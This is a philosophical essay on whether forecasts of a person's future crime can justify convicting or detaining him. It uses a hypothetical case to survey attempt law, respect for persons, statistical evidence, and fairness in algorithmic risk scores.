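Greene cites Yaffe in support of the counterfactual reading, but Yaffe's condition concerns what a person is committed to now, not what he will do. It can therefore be true of a man who would almost certainly have lost his nerve, whereas a forecast must also account for the chance that he will change his mind.

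Brink doubts that a lighter sentence is the right response to someone who abandons a crime for good reasons just after starting it. Judges can refuse leniency, and they consider it only after a guilty verdict, although such a person hardly seems guilty of anything.

Brink also thinks Yaffe's test can be met too early, while someone is still planning a crime in his head. Yaffe doesn't want courts to punish pure thought, so he requires an outward act that furthers the plan as evidence of the commitment. Brink replies that other things, such as a reliable brain scan, could provide that evidence. He borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a man who plans a crime in his head and writes candidly about it on his blog. The posts are public evidence of his commitment, even though they are not steps in the plan. Duff (2012), in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*,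 similarly objects that Yaffe gives no plausible way to distinguish attempts from "mere preparation".

Brink prefers to think of an attempt as something people complete by degrees. It is complete only at the last act, such as pulling the trigger. The closer someone comes to that act, the more blame he deserves and the less a change of heart should excuse him. On this view, there may be no single moment when Hale makes the choice that matters. Courts still have to convict or acquit him, so they need a threshold, and Brink accepts that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

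### A step and a score

A critic of Greene can grant that precogs are better witnesses than John's friends and still think the two stories differ. John drove to Joan's house with a gun, and a court can ask him why. He can deny it, say he was returning the gun to its owner, or admit what he meant to do. A risk score is produced by other people's software, so it isn't something John did. He may not know it exists, and he can't justify or regret it. A more accurate score would make a court more confident about his future without giving him anything more to answer for.

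Greene's supporters could respond that driving to a house is harmless in itself. Few people would imprison John for years just for the drive, so the murder he would have committed seems to explain his prison sentence. But John's purpose was already part of what he did. Driving to a house to kill someone is a different act from driving there to collect a suitcase, even if the two look the same from the street.

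John in Science Fiction also has a purpose, since he is plotting a murder, and Kaiserman holds that an intention can be culpable before anyone acts on it. The critic can therefore say that John should answer for the plot, but not for a murder he had not begun to carry out.

### A profile, a typed plan and a purchase

Suppose the report on Hale came only from a demographic profile covering his age, sex and neighbourhood. None of these is something he did towards an attack, so on the actual reading the profile supplies no part of an attempt. On the counterfactual reading it is evidence of what he would do, though usually weak evidence. If profiles ever became accurate enough, someone who held the counterfactual reading in its pure form would have no principled reason to require a step towards the attack as well. This is a problem for that reading, separate from the complaint that a profile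 is not individualized evidence.

Typing a plan into a chatbot is an act and much better evidence of an intention, but it usually isn't a step in the plan. Hale gets no closer to Ames by describing an attack to a chatbot, just as Bratman's blogger gets no closer to his crime by posting about it. Posner warned that if talk were a substantial step, a man who often said he was planning to rob a bank but never did anything about it would be guilty of attempted robbery. On the counterfactual reading, the typed plan matters to the extent that it helps predict an attack, and Posner's point was that most such talk predicts very little.

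The answer may change if Hale uses the chatbot to carry out his plan. Asking it to work out where Ames parks on Thursdays is much like searching for a victim, which is on the Code's list. A written threat can also be a crime itself, as in Zhou's case, but then the court is punishing the threat.

Buying materials can bring the crime closer, so it is the most likely of the three to count as a step on the actual reading. On the counterfactual reading, it is also evidence that Hale will go beyond talk. But the Code's example covers only materials with no lawful purpose in the circumstances, and most of what an attacker buys has ordinary uses.

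In February 2018 Vermont police arrested Jack Sawyer, who was 18, and said he had told them of a plan for a shooting at his former high school. He let them search his car, where they found a diary called "The Journal of an Active Shooter" and a shotgun and ammunition that he had bought legally, according to GBH's *A Vermont Teen Planned a School Shooting* (2019). The state's Supreme Court ruled that planning a crime does not amount to attempting it. Prosecutors then dropped the four most serious charges, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

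Vermont's legislators responded by creating an offence of domestic terrorism, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers anyone who takes a substantial step towards a crime with the intent to kill or seriously injure several people. Walters (2018) reports in *House Gives Swift Approval to Domestic Terrorism Bill* that many legislators had worried about creating a crime that required no overt act, so the House defined the step in a way meant to exclude mere thought or speech. The current statute, the Vermont Legislature's *§ 3521. Domestic Terrorism*, defines a substantial step as conduct "strongly corroborative" of the intent to complete the offence.

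A legally bought shotgun might meet that definition if a diary shows why its owner wanted it. A typed plan could likewise show the purpose of an ordinary purchase, but the plan is not itself a step. Hale has bought no weapon. Unless something else he bought was for the attack, the report on him contains no step, and under the Code a court could not convict him of attempted murder, however likely the attack was.

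## The view that respect for persons forbids treating choices as forecasts

The officer could still detain Hale without charging him or claiming he deserves it. Critics who appeal to respect for persons think she would wrong him even then.

Their argument starts from the fact that Hale, as a responsible agent, can respond to the reasons not to attack Ames. If the officer locks him up because of the forecast, she makes no appeal to those reasons and prepares for the attack as she would for a flood. This denies him the standing of someone who can still decide to stay at home. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (Douglas 2019) quotes a full statement of this argument by the legal scholar Denise Meyerson. She wrote that preventive measures assume that people who can choose not to cause harm will cause it, "thereby denying them the opportunity to choose differently". Smilansky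 made a similar point about Algy's window of moral opportunity, but he was objecting to punishment, while Meyerson's argument covers any loss of liberty based on a forecast.

### Strawson's two stances

Philosophers who argue this way often draw on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which introduced the participant and objective stances, or "attitudes" as he called them. He tied the participant attitude to feelings such as resentment at a betrayal and gratitude for a sacrifice. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as "an object of social policy", a phrase from the essay that Kornblith quotes in *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness.

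Strawson thought the objective attitude was sometimes acceptable. People take it towards some individuals all the time and towards many others occasionally. But he thought nobody could take it towards everyone, and that human relationships would lose much of their worth if anyone did.

His subject was free will, so applying the distinction to police forecasts extends it. A report that gives the officer a name, a probability and a week encourages her to think about containment, such as how many colleagues she needs and where to post them. She may never ask what Hale has against Ames. But the report doesn't force this attitude on her, since she could also read it and go to talk to Hale.

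### Predicting people and trusting them

The philosopher Berislav Marušić applied Strawson's distinction to beliefs about what people will do. In an interview with Richard Marshall about his book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he said that Strawson and Jean-Paul Sartre both show what is wrong with seeing people as "objects of prediction".

Marušić begins with how people view their own future. Suppose a runner wants to enter a marathon that allots places by lottery. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place, and people with her record have an 80 per cent chance of running if they get one. The lottery isn't up to her, so she can only estimate how it will go. Whether she then runs is up to her, barring injuries and other accidents, so Marušić thinks she should settle that question by deciding. If she settles it by the odds instead, she denies her own freedom, which is close to what Sartre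 called bad faith. She should still treat her record as a sign of how hard the training will be.

Nobody else can make the runner's decision, but Marušić thinks that other people need not rely on prediction either. Kornblith gives the example of Mary, who has often failed to give up smoking and now promises Ibrahim that she will quit. On Marušić's view, Ibrahim can believe her because he trusts her, even though her record gives him little reason to expect her to succeed.

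Suppose Hale tells the officer that he would never hurt Ames. Marušić's view suggests that she can take him at his word. If she only enters his statement into the system, which lowers the estimated probability of an attack by a few points, she has treated it as a symptom. But Marušić adds that trust is not always justified, so people must consider whether someone is trustworthy. He also allows a bookmaker to set odds on other people's athletic efforts from the evidence alone. An officer who has never met Hale, and who has Ames to protect, is more like the bookmaker than like Ibrahim. Critics of preemption therefore need to explain why officials owe trust to strangers.

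### Civic trust

Duff (2013) argues in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* that citizens owe each other a modest trust simply as citizens. He says he would feel insulted if he approached a stranger to ask for directions and the stranger produced a weapon, because nothing he had done gave the stranger reason to assume the worst. In his view, officials owe citizens the same trust until the citizens' own conduct shows that they don't merit it.

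Duff calls this a civic presumption of innocence, and he extends it to future crimes. He thinks it would be odd to presume a responsible person innocent of particular past crimes while treating him as very likely to offend. Jean Floud and Warren Young had similarly written of a citizen's "right to be presumed free of harmful intentions" in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981).

This trust is compatible with many precautions. A burglar alarm normally hinders only people trying to break in. Airport security restricts people with no criminal plans, but it restricts every passenger alike. Duff finds precautions harder to justify when officials aim them at selected groups, and he doesn't think it is enough to show that members of those groups are statistically more dangerous.

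Evidence against a particular person can also weaken the presumption. A court may require bail from a defendant or limit where he goes before trial. Duff regards these conditions as ways for the defendant to reassure his fellow citizens. But the suspicion has to end, so Duff rejects a lasting status of "continuing suspect" for acquitted defendants. A risk score that applied to someone for years would create a similar status, possibly for someone who had never been charged.

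On this account, only Hale's conduct can give the officer a reason to withdraw her trust, so a forecast based on his age and neighbourhood gives her none. His messages are conduct, and if he has repeatedly written that he wants Ames dead, he has given people some reason to doubt him.

Some legal theorists prefer to confine the presumption of innocence to criminal proceedings, where it has a fairly definite meaning. Replying to five critics in *Presumptions Broad and Narrow*, Duff (2013) granted that their case was strong but maintained that moral presumptions should still guide how officials and citizens treat each other elsewhere. However, an appeal to civic trust doesn't establish how much doubt would justify a police officer in detaining someone overnight.

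### Desert or disease

Stephen Morse, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, defends a more definite rule in *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999). He writes that a state normally confines a dangerous person either because he has culpably committed a crime or because he isn't responsible for the danger he presents. For example, it may imprison a burglar or hospitalize a man whose delusions make him violent. Morse argues that a state devoted to liberty and autonomy has no warrant to confine a responsible person who has done nothing wrong. He treats quarantine separately, as a measure against microorganisms rather than conduct.

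Morse (2011), in *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, called this body of law "desert/disease jurisprudence" and opposed attempts to extend it. Some American states, for example, commit sex offenders to institutions as mentally abnormal, sexually violent predators. The Supreme Court has accepted this as civil commitment, but Morse calls it punishment by other means. Officials would face the same temptation with Hale, because the easiest way to detain him lawfully might be to find a doctor who will say he is ill. If he is not ill, the diagnosis would add to the disrespect, since it would deny that he is a responsible agent at all.

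Nothing in the report suggests that Hale is ill, and he has committed no crime. Morse's rule therefore forbids the officer to detain him, however accurate the forecast is. Morse accepts that limits of this kind make the public less safe, and in this case Ames would be the person at risk. States don't always accept that risk. According to *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, the law leaves a gap where it gives no power to confine some dangerous people, legislators and officials have tried to fill it openly or covertly, and purely preventive detention is more common than most people assume.

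### Evidence about people

Kornblith rejects the assumption that relying on evidence about people conflicts with relating to them as persons. When his wife tells him she will be late for dinner, he believes her. He thinks his belief rests on her record of honesty, even though he doesn't stop to review it. He has an otherwise reliable friend, Jerry, who sees no faults in his own children. Kornblith discounts what Jerry says about their achievements, but the two remain friends.

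Strawson feared that the objective attitude would damage relationships, and Kornblith thinks he exaggerated. That Kornblith's wife has thoughts and feelings is an objective fact, so he still sees a person when he looks at her objectively. When someone has such a serious disorder of character that nobody can be close to them, Kornblith blames the disorder, not the person who notices it. He also thinks Ibrahim may reasonably ask Mary why this attempt to stop smoking will go better than the last. She could reply that making similar promises has helped her before, which would reassure him more than a demand that he trust her.

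In *From Outside of Ethics*, a review of Marušić's book, Vavova (2018) calls the claim of disrespect "largely metaphorical". She points out that if predicting someone's actions from evidence is disrespectful, Marušić's bookmaker must be disrespectful too. She also argues that someone who studies his past failures to plan around them is taking his agency seriously. In one of her examples, a gambler wants to quit but plans to keep visiting the casino with his friends and rely on willpower. Vavova would like to shake him by the shoulders and tell him that he will fail, which would be disrespectful if Marušić were right.

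Vavova also doubts that trust can do without evidence. Marušić needs to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability, because he wants Ibrahim to consider whether Mary is trustworthy without making a forecast from her reliability. But Ibrahim would investigate both in the same way, by looking at Mary's honesty, character and record.

Kornblith and Vavova argue convincingly that one person can predict another's behaviour without disrespecting them. Their examples give less support to preemption, because Vavova warns the gambler that he will fail, so that he can change his plan, and Kornblith doesn't stop Jerry from boasting. A critic can accept everything they say about evidence and still object to the officer locking Hale up.

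### Prediction and decision

In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi explains how a choice can be predictable and still be up to the person who makes it. She compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You predict a loss by considering evidence such as your opponent's skill, but you decide to lose by considering what would be good about losing, such as saving your strength. Because predicting and deciding answer different questions, no amount of evidence about what you will do is a decision to do it.

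Hieronymi disagrees with the many philosophers who have concluded that people must ignore predictions about themselves when they decide. Suppose a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you believe her although you haven't made up your mind. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't have to forget what she said. You may simply think how well she knows you.

Hieronymi distinguishes certain outcomes from impervious ones, which no decision of yours will affect. If a genetic condition carries a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness that you can do nothing about, the illness is uncertain but impervious. The adoption may be certain, but it will happen only if you decide on it, so you still have to deliberate.

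She is writing about people who predict their own choices, but the distinction also exposes a gap in the argument about Hale. Critics of preemption say that the officer treats his attack like a flood. The officer might instead believe that he will probably decide to attack Ames and that the decision is entirely his. If so, making the forecast does not by itself amount to treating his choice as a mere event. The forecast does give her a reason to talk to him, since a good argument or a credible warning may change his mind. If she has time to try to influence his decision but only plans around it, she is treating it as something no argument or warning could change, and the critics' complaint is much more plausible.

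People sometimes plan around bad decisions they expect to make, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Hieronymi sees a defect in this, because the person can't count on himself to choose well later, but she also recommends it as a strategy. Hale might ask his brother to keep his car keys for the week. The brother would then restrict him because of a forecast, but at Hale's request, and few people would call that disrespectful.

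### Whether restraint is always disrespectful

The case is harder if Hale does not consent. Douglas looked for a principle of respect that would condemn every case of preventive detention and found none. He was discussing offenders whom the state had already punished as much as it could justify, but most of his examples apply to Hale too.

If respect forbade officials to treat people as they might treat dangerous animals, it would forbid the barriers that keep drivers from crossing into oncoming traffic. A weaker principle might require officials who restrain people to reason with them too. Officials could satisfy it by combining detention with talking therapy, as they often do.

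Perhaps the insult is the judgment that someone responds less well than most people to moral reasons. Douglas replies that officials who impose ordinary punishment make much the same judgment about offenders, and many opponents of preventive detention accept punishment. Officials might also detain someone without making that judgment. The officer could think Hale is a normal man under unusual strain.

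A critic might therefore object only to predictions of future wrongdoing. Douglas imagines a state that knows very rich people commit more tax fraud than others and concentrates its precautions on them. The state is acting on a prediction of moral failure, but it doesn't obviously disrespect the rich. The difference may be that people are usually responsible for being very rich, while nobody is responsible for his age. If that difference matters, it counts against detaining Hale because of a demographic profile, but not against detaining him because of plans he has announced.

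Douglas also considers whether it matters that detention does serious harm while closing a tax loophole may not. He can't see why it should if the disrespect lies in what officials think of the person. But the disrespect may lie in what they take from him. A taxpayer who loses a loophole still decides almost everything else about his life, whereas Hale, in detention, would temporarily lose most of his decisions, including many that have nothing to do with Ames. A critic can object to this whatever the officer thinks of Hale's character. This version of the objection comes in degrees, so it supports a strong presumption against detaining responsible people rather than an absolute ban.

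### Predictions as exercises of power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz is suspicious of predictions about people even when no one is restrained because of them. In *Prophecy* (2026), she writes that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She argues that even a sincere prediction can influence what people do. She also holds that there are no facts about the future, so a prediction about a human being is only a guess.

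Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), is critical of Véliz's book. He thinks some statements about the future are already true, such as that two and two will make four tomorrow. He doubts that scientific or optimistic predictions are power moves, and he notes that Véliz uses statistical expectations herself, as when she observes that if two random Americans earn $10 million a year between them, one of them probably earns nearly all of it.

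Véliz's claim about facts depends on a disputed view of time, as Wiśniewski's reply to Beebee did, but her claim about power does not. If the officer shows the report to Hale's landlord and bank, Hale may lose his flat and a loan, even though nobody has detained him and the forecast may be wrong. Hearing the forecast might also change how he behaves, though experiments would have to test that. But influencing people isn't always disrespectful. A doctor who tells a smoker that she will probably have a heart attack is trying to change her behaviour by giving her a reason that she can weigh for herself.

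### Predicting for a patient who cannot choose

Some people propose acting on predicted choices out of respect. When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors often ask his family what he would have wanted, and relatives may find it hard to say. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, an AI model that would estimate which treatment the patient would choose. It would be trained on material specific to him, such as his earlier treatment decisions. An earlier proposal would have inferred his preferences from those of people with similar demographic characteristics. Critics objected that this was the wrong kind of information, because it might not reflect his own values or his reasons for holding them. Earp and his colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet that objection.

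If respect forbade treating choices as forecasts, it would forbid this system. Forbidding it seems wrong, because the patient may otherwise be given a treatment he would have refused. The predictor wouldn't override the patient's choice, because he can't currently make one. His doctors would also be trying to carry out the choice predicted for him, whereas the officer would be trying to prevent the one predicted for Hale.

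The example still partly supports the respect argument. Suppose the patient wakes up and can think clearly, but his doctors keep following the model because it has an excellent record. He could fairly complain that they should have asked him, even if the model correctly predicted his answer, because the choice of treatment is his and a correct prediction doesn't make it for him. The officer can likewise ask Hale, who is awake throughout.

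### Believing, telling, warning and restraining

Duff's civic presumption governs how people behave, not what they privately believe. The officer therefore doesn't violate it by thinking Hale will probably attack Ames. She could still be unfair to Hale if she based that belief on poor evidence.

Telling Hale about the forecast gives him a chance to answer it. He may be offended, as Duff would be by the stranger with the weapon, but he may also explain that he has already settled his dispute with Ames. Telling other people can be worse. Duff thinks citizens breach the civic presumption when they daub accusations on a man's house or shut him out of public places. Ames needs a warning to protect herself, but most of Hale's neighbours don't, and some of them might treat him as Duff describes.

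The officer can also warn Hale that he will go to prison if he attacks Ames. Duff includes the fear of punishment among the reasons that citizens can trust each other to respond to, and a threat of punishment still leaves the decision to Hale, though it may look like managing him.

The case against restraining Hale is strongest when the forecast rests on a demographic profile, the officer has time to talk to him, and the detention would have no fixed end. It is weakest when he is already on Ames's drive with a knife, because an officer who stops him then is responding to what he is doing and would stop anyone else who did the same.

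In the days before that, the officer could ask Hale for reassurance. He might agree to stay off Ames's street for the week or to let a friend keep him company. Duff defends duties of this kind for defendants awaiting trial, because he thinks people should reassure their fellow citizens when there is reason to doubt their intentions. That reasoning could extend to Hale if the doubts come from his own messages. But Hale may refuse, or he may agree and the officer may not believe him. Morse's rule would then require her to leave him at liberty and protect Ames by other means, perhaps with a guard at Ames's house. The guard might fail, and respect for Hale does not settle how much of that risk Ames should have to bear.

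## The view that fairness forbids judging a person by statistics

The report on Hale may be based largely on what other people have done. Critics who appeal to fairness think this is a poor reason to burden him, however reliable the statistics are. Their objection applies to judgments about past crimes as well as predictions of future ones.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) discusses a stadium event with a thousand spectators, only ten of whom bought tickets. A court knows only that John was one of the spectators, so the chance that he got in without paying is 99 per cent. Most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that figure. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos misidentified people one time in a hundred. Since the risk of convicting an innocent man is the same in both cases,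 something other than the probability must explain the difference.

### Evidence with a causal connection

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes two men, Tice and Simonson, who separately follow a hunter they both hate and fire at him at the same moment. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five. One pellet kills the hunter, and nobody can tell who fired it. The probability that Tice killed him is 95 per cent, but Thomson expects her readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

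She suggests that the missing element is a causal connection between the evidence and the crime. If a witness says that a red cab caused an accident, the colour of the cab would explain why the witness remembers red. Evidence can also come from a cause of the event. If a cab company gave its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its cabs crashed that night. Or one thing may explain both the evidence and the event, as when a driver's drunkenness leads him to cause an accident and then hit a parked car four blocks away.

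Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. A company's hiring figures can be individualized evidence that it rejected an applicant because of his race, if an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. She also accepts that eyewitnesses may be less reliable than statistics. But she argues that a jury convicting Tice on the pellet count would be right only by luck, whereas causal evidence, when it is what it appears to be, guarantees that the verdict is true. Jurors can't be certain that they have such a guarantee, but in a criminal trial they should be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt.

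An attack that hasn't happened cannot have left a fingerprint or a witness, so evidence about Hale must be connected with it in one of the other ways. An intention to attack Ames would explain both his messages and the attack, which makes the messages individualized evidence in Thomson's sense. His age and neighbourhood are not individualized evidence unless they would help to cause the attack. Critics of profiling may find this exception too generous, because if living on a violent street makes men more violent, Hale's address seems to count as individualized evidence, like the drivers' party.

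The guarantee is harder to obtain. In one of Thomson's examples, Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so Bert has a 95 per cent chance of losing. Even if Bert loses, Alfred did not know that he would. Alice knows that the seller tore up Bertha's stub and that the organizers will draw from the stubs, which ensures that Bertha will lose. Hale's messages are better evidence than a count of tickets, but they don't settle the outcome as the torn stub does, because he can still change his mind.

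### Evidence that is sensitive to the truth

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and explain the puzzle through what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. Suppose a bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Had it belonged to another company, she would probably have said so. A court that knew only that Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the local buses would blame the company whichever bus was involved. Similarly, a court relying on the stadium figures would convict John even if he were one of the ten who paid. DNA evidence is also probabilistic, but a belief based on it is sensitive, because investigators would probably not have found a man's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime.

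To apply the test to Hale, the officer has to ask whether she would have received the same report if he were not going to attack. If the report rests on his age and neighbourhood, she would have. If it rests on his messages, the answer depends on why he would not have attacked. He would not have written them if he had never wanted to hurt Ames. But he might have meant every word until Thursday and then lost his nerve on her drive, in which case the report would have been the same. No evidence from Monday can reflect a change of heart that comes on Thursday for reasons nobody could foresee. The officer can get more sensitive evidence by waiting, but waiting endangers Ames.

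It isn't obvious why a court should care about sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their own children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that doesn't require sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would make a fetish of sensitivity, because accuracy matters more to the people whom courts might convict. The legal scholar Michael Pardo holds that courts should look for safety instead, meaning roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt the value of safety too, and remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy.

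Enoch and colleagues defend courts' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence by appealing to incentives. If 98 per cent of the spectators are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. They take the idea from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why courts seldom convict on character evidence. Someone deciding whether to commit a crime can't change his earlier record, so convicting people on their records gives him no reason to refrain.

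The same reasoning applies to preemption. If officers detain men for their age and neighbourhood, a man who fits that description can't avoid detention by behaving well, whereas if they act on written threats, he can avoid it by not making any. A criminal record falls in between, because Hale can't shorten his record this week, but a rule that counts records gives people without one a reason to avoid getting one.

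However, on this explanation, Hale has no complaint of his own. An officer who detained him because of his postcode would be following a policy that deters crime badly, which is a problem for the whole city. Thomson's account is closer to the complaint he would want to make, because she thinks it unjust to the defendant to impose a penalty on the basis of a lucky guess. Enoch and colleagues allow for a similar complaint when they suggest that blaming a person may require knowledge. They also observe that people often accept statistics without suspicion when allocating resources or taking precautions. Few would object to an extra patrol outside the stadium. The puzzle therefore counts more clearly against measures that resemble a verdict on Hale than against those that only make Ames safer.

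### The right to be treated as an individual

Employers sometimes prefer male applicants because they expect more women to leave work to raise children. As *Differences That Make a Difference* describes it, this seems unfair to a well-qualified woman who has never considered leaving, and she may protest, "Don't judge me by my group!" Many people believe that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual, and that statistical judgments violate that right.

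The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that any evidence is free of generalization. An employer who interviews the woman has to rely on how people who gave similar answers turned out, and an officer who reads Hale's messages relies on what people who write such things tend to do. If treating people as individuals means never generalizing about them, nobody has ever been treated as an individual. If it means using all the relevant information, the officer could treat Hale as an individual by adding more statistics to the report, including those about Hale's neighbourhood.

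Thomson answers part of this. She allows that a jury may need statistics to judge how far to trust a witness, including whether the redness of the cab really caused the witness to say "red". But the testimony still has a connection with the accident that a count of cabs lacks.

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, gives a different answer, based on what the evidence is about. On his account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, and not disparaging her capacity to choose for herself. An employer may therefore know the statistics about women, but he may not ignore the career this applicant has built. The officer may likewise look at Hale's age, as long as she also considers how he has handled earlier quarrels.

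Eidelson's account explains why the young woman's protest is reasonable without condemning all use of statistics. It is less helpful to someone about whom officials know little. If the officer has only a profile and no time to find out more, she has no evidence about Hale's choices that she could neglect. "Reasonable weight" is also vague enough that she could consider his choices and still follow the profile.

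The philosopher Renée Jorgensen's "Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law" (2022) sets firmer limits. Jorgensen interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of living under law. Officials may use statistical predictions, but citizens must be able to anticipate which facts about them will be used and to avoid those facts by their own choices. This rules out traits that people don't choose, as well as facts that reflect an unjust distribution of advantages, such as an address in a district that someone can't afford to leave.

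Hale could easily have foreseen that threatening Ames would interest the police, but not that buying gloves, cancelling a gym membership and shopping late at night would together raise his score. A machine-learning system may rely on thousands of such combinations, so it could fail Jorgensen's standard even if it considered only things Hale chose to do. Police forces might object that a published list of predictors would also help attackers, because a man who learns that threats attract attention may stop sending them without giving up his plan.

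### Evidence that depends on injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for deciding where to send police officers. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. The predictive system seems less fair, even though both systems send officers mainly to minority neighbourhoods, where violent crime is concentrated, and both expose innocent residents to mistaken stops and arrests.

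One explanation is that prediction disrespects people's agency, while a camera only records what they have done. Loi and colleagues reject it for three reasons. First, people can be predictable and still be agents, unless free will requires that their circumstances and character don't predictably influence what they do. Second, the predictive system makes forecasts about neighbourhoods, not particular residents. Third, they imagine two tools for estimating whether an offender will reoffend, one based on income and postcode and the other on stress markers such as cortisol and heart rate. Neither tool uses information about how the person deliberates, yet they think many people would find the physiological one less troubling. If so, disrespect for agency can't explain the difference.

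Much of this doesn't apply to Hale. The report names him, so the officer can't use the point about neighbourhoods as a defence. Some readers will also react the opposite way to the cortisol test, since nobody controls his own cortisol, and a man detained for it might well feel that officials were treating him as a specimen. Loi and colleagues make a good case that predictive policing of places has a problem that isn't about agency, but they don't show that agency is irrelevant when a forecast concerns one person's choice.

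They also doubt that sensitivity explains the difference. A city that sends officers to a large event would have sent them even if no crime was going to happen there, and hardly anyone objects.

Under their own proposal, a counterfactual test, evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. In the United States, redlining, the practice of denying loans and investment to minority districts, contributed to segregation, which led to underfunded schools, unemployment, poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, the locations of past crimes would probably be a poor guide to where the next ones would happen, so the historical records fail the test. Camera footage passes because cameras would still record crimes in a just society. Records of theft around a busy station also pass, because crowds would still attract pickpockets.

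Loi and colleagues conclude that officials should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people, and more willing to use it to help them. For example, a city could respond to the same crime records with better street lighting or community mediation. Risk scores based on arrests, addresses and employment would largely fail the test, while a threat made during an offence or a stated intention to flee would pass.

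Hale's messages pass the test for the same reason. His address may fail it, and if so, the address is a better reason for the officer to offer him help than to detain him. The test can be hard to apply, since nobody has observed a society without these injustices, but Loi and colleagues ask only for reasonable confidence based on what is known about causes. A larger problem is that some evidence that seems unfair may pass. If men would commit more violence than women even in a just society, Hale's sex passes the test, although he didn't choose it and Jorgensen would exclude it.

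### Unequal errors between groups

A forecasting system can also burden the harmless members of one group more than those of another, even when its warnings are equally reliable for both. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people the system flags would offend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who would offend. The groups differ only in their base rates, the share of people who would offend, which are 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. With a thousand people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

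| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 500 | 200 |
| Would offend and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but would not offend | 200 | 80 |
| Would not offend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the system flags. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula connecting it to the other quantities:

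FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of future offenders whom the system misses. The share it detects is therefore 1 − FNR. Multiplying the base rate by this share gives the correctly flagged people as a fraction of the whole group. There are on average (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for each correctly flagged person, so multiplying by this ratio gives the false alarms as a fraction of the whole group. Dividing that by the harmless fraction of the group, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

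For group A, this is 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. For group B, it is 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1. A harmless person in group A is therefore four times as likely to be flagged.

As long as the base rates differ and the system makes false alarms, no designer can make all three measures equal across groups. A police force could lower group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent and keep its warnings equally reliable, but the system would then detect only 15 per cent of the group's future offenders instead of 60. If most of these offenders' victims also belong to group A, the group would face fewer false alarms but suffer most of the harm from the additional missed offenders.

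Defenders of the system can say that a flag means the same thing for everyone, since flagged people in both groups are equally likely to offend. Critics can answer that a harmless woman in group A runs a greater risk of a police visit than one in the other group because of what other members of her group will do. Both are right about the figures, but they disagree about whether to compare flagged people or harmless people across the two groups.

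Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view Loi and colleagues discuss, think the gap matters more when the worse-treated group already suffers from injustice. This helps explain why unequal errors between racial groups cause more concern than unequal errors between owners of red and blue cars. Loi and colleagues add that equalizing the error rates of their two policing systems would not make prediction seem as fair as the cameras. The base rates may also be wrong if they come from arrests in neighbourhoods that police watch more closely.

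### The objection to predictive optimization

In "Against Predictive Optimization" (2022), the computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticize the practice they call "predictive optimization", in which officials or companies use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on the predictions. Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and the paper gives seven reasons to doubt these promises.

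Several of these reasons concern mistakes. Social outcomes are hard to predict, the people a system judges may differ from those in its training data, and it may work less well for some groups. Developers may also measure the wrong thing, for example by predicting arrests when they care about crimes. Other reasons are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that people may change their behaviour to get a better score, and that giving them a real chance to contest a decision takes time, which reduces the promised savings.

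Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop this last reason in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain because she already knows what umbrellas do, but officials often don't know what their interventions do. They therefore distinguish choosing people by the risk they would face without help from choosing them by how much an intervention would change the outcome.

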